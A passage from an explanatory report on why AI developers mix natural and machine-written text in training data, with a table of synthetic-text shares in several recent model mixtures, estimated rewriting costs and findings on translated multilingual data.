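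The rule explains why developers mix sources instead of using them up one at a time. The more they repeat a source, the less each additional token from it helps, until a more expensive source offers better value. Rewrites can be worth including even earlier, since Roberts and colleagues found that a mix with 32% rewrites worked best when natural text was plentiful.

### What developers already mix

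Recent model reports show that developers add machine-written text long before they use the whole web.

| Model | Size of training mixture | Machine-written text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 25 trillion tokens | at least 2.1 trillion | at least 8% |
| Trinity Large | 20 trillion tokens | over 8 trillion | about 40% |
| Phi-4 | 10 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion | 55% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | about 34 trillion tokens | none intended | about 0% |

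All four mixtures are smaller than even the low estimate of 50 trillion usable tokens. Sirovatka and colleagues report that about 6.5 trillion of Trinity's synthetic tokens were rewritten web pages, 1 trillion were in languages other than English, and 0.8 trillion were code. At the prices above, rewriting 8 trillion tokens would cost from $0.5 million with a small model to $14 million with a large one.

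A shortage of text only partly explains these choices. For Trinity, the data company DatologyAI rewrote high-quality pages to make their information clearer and denser. It also used models because some languages have little text. Its source collection had only 25 billion tokens of Hindi pages, compared with about a trillion of Russian. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (DatologyAI, 2026) found that adding translations of good English pages improved test results in other languages by an average of 5%, while translations of random pages barely helped.

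Cost is probably not why Microsoft AI kept machine-written text out of MAI-Thinking-1. Replacing a third of the model's 30-trillion-token main dataset with cheap rewrites would have cost about $600,000, compared with roughly $9 million for the computing to train on that dataset.
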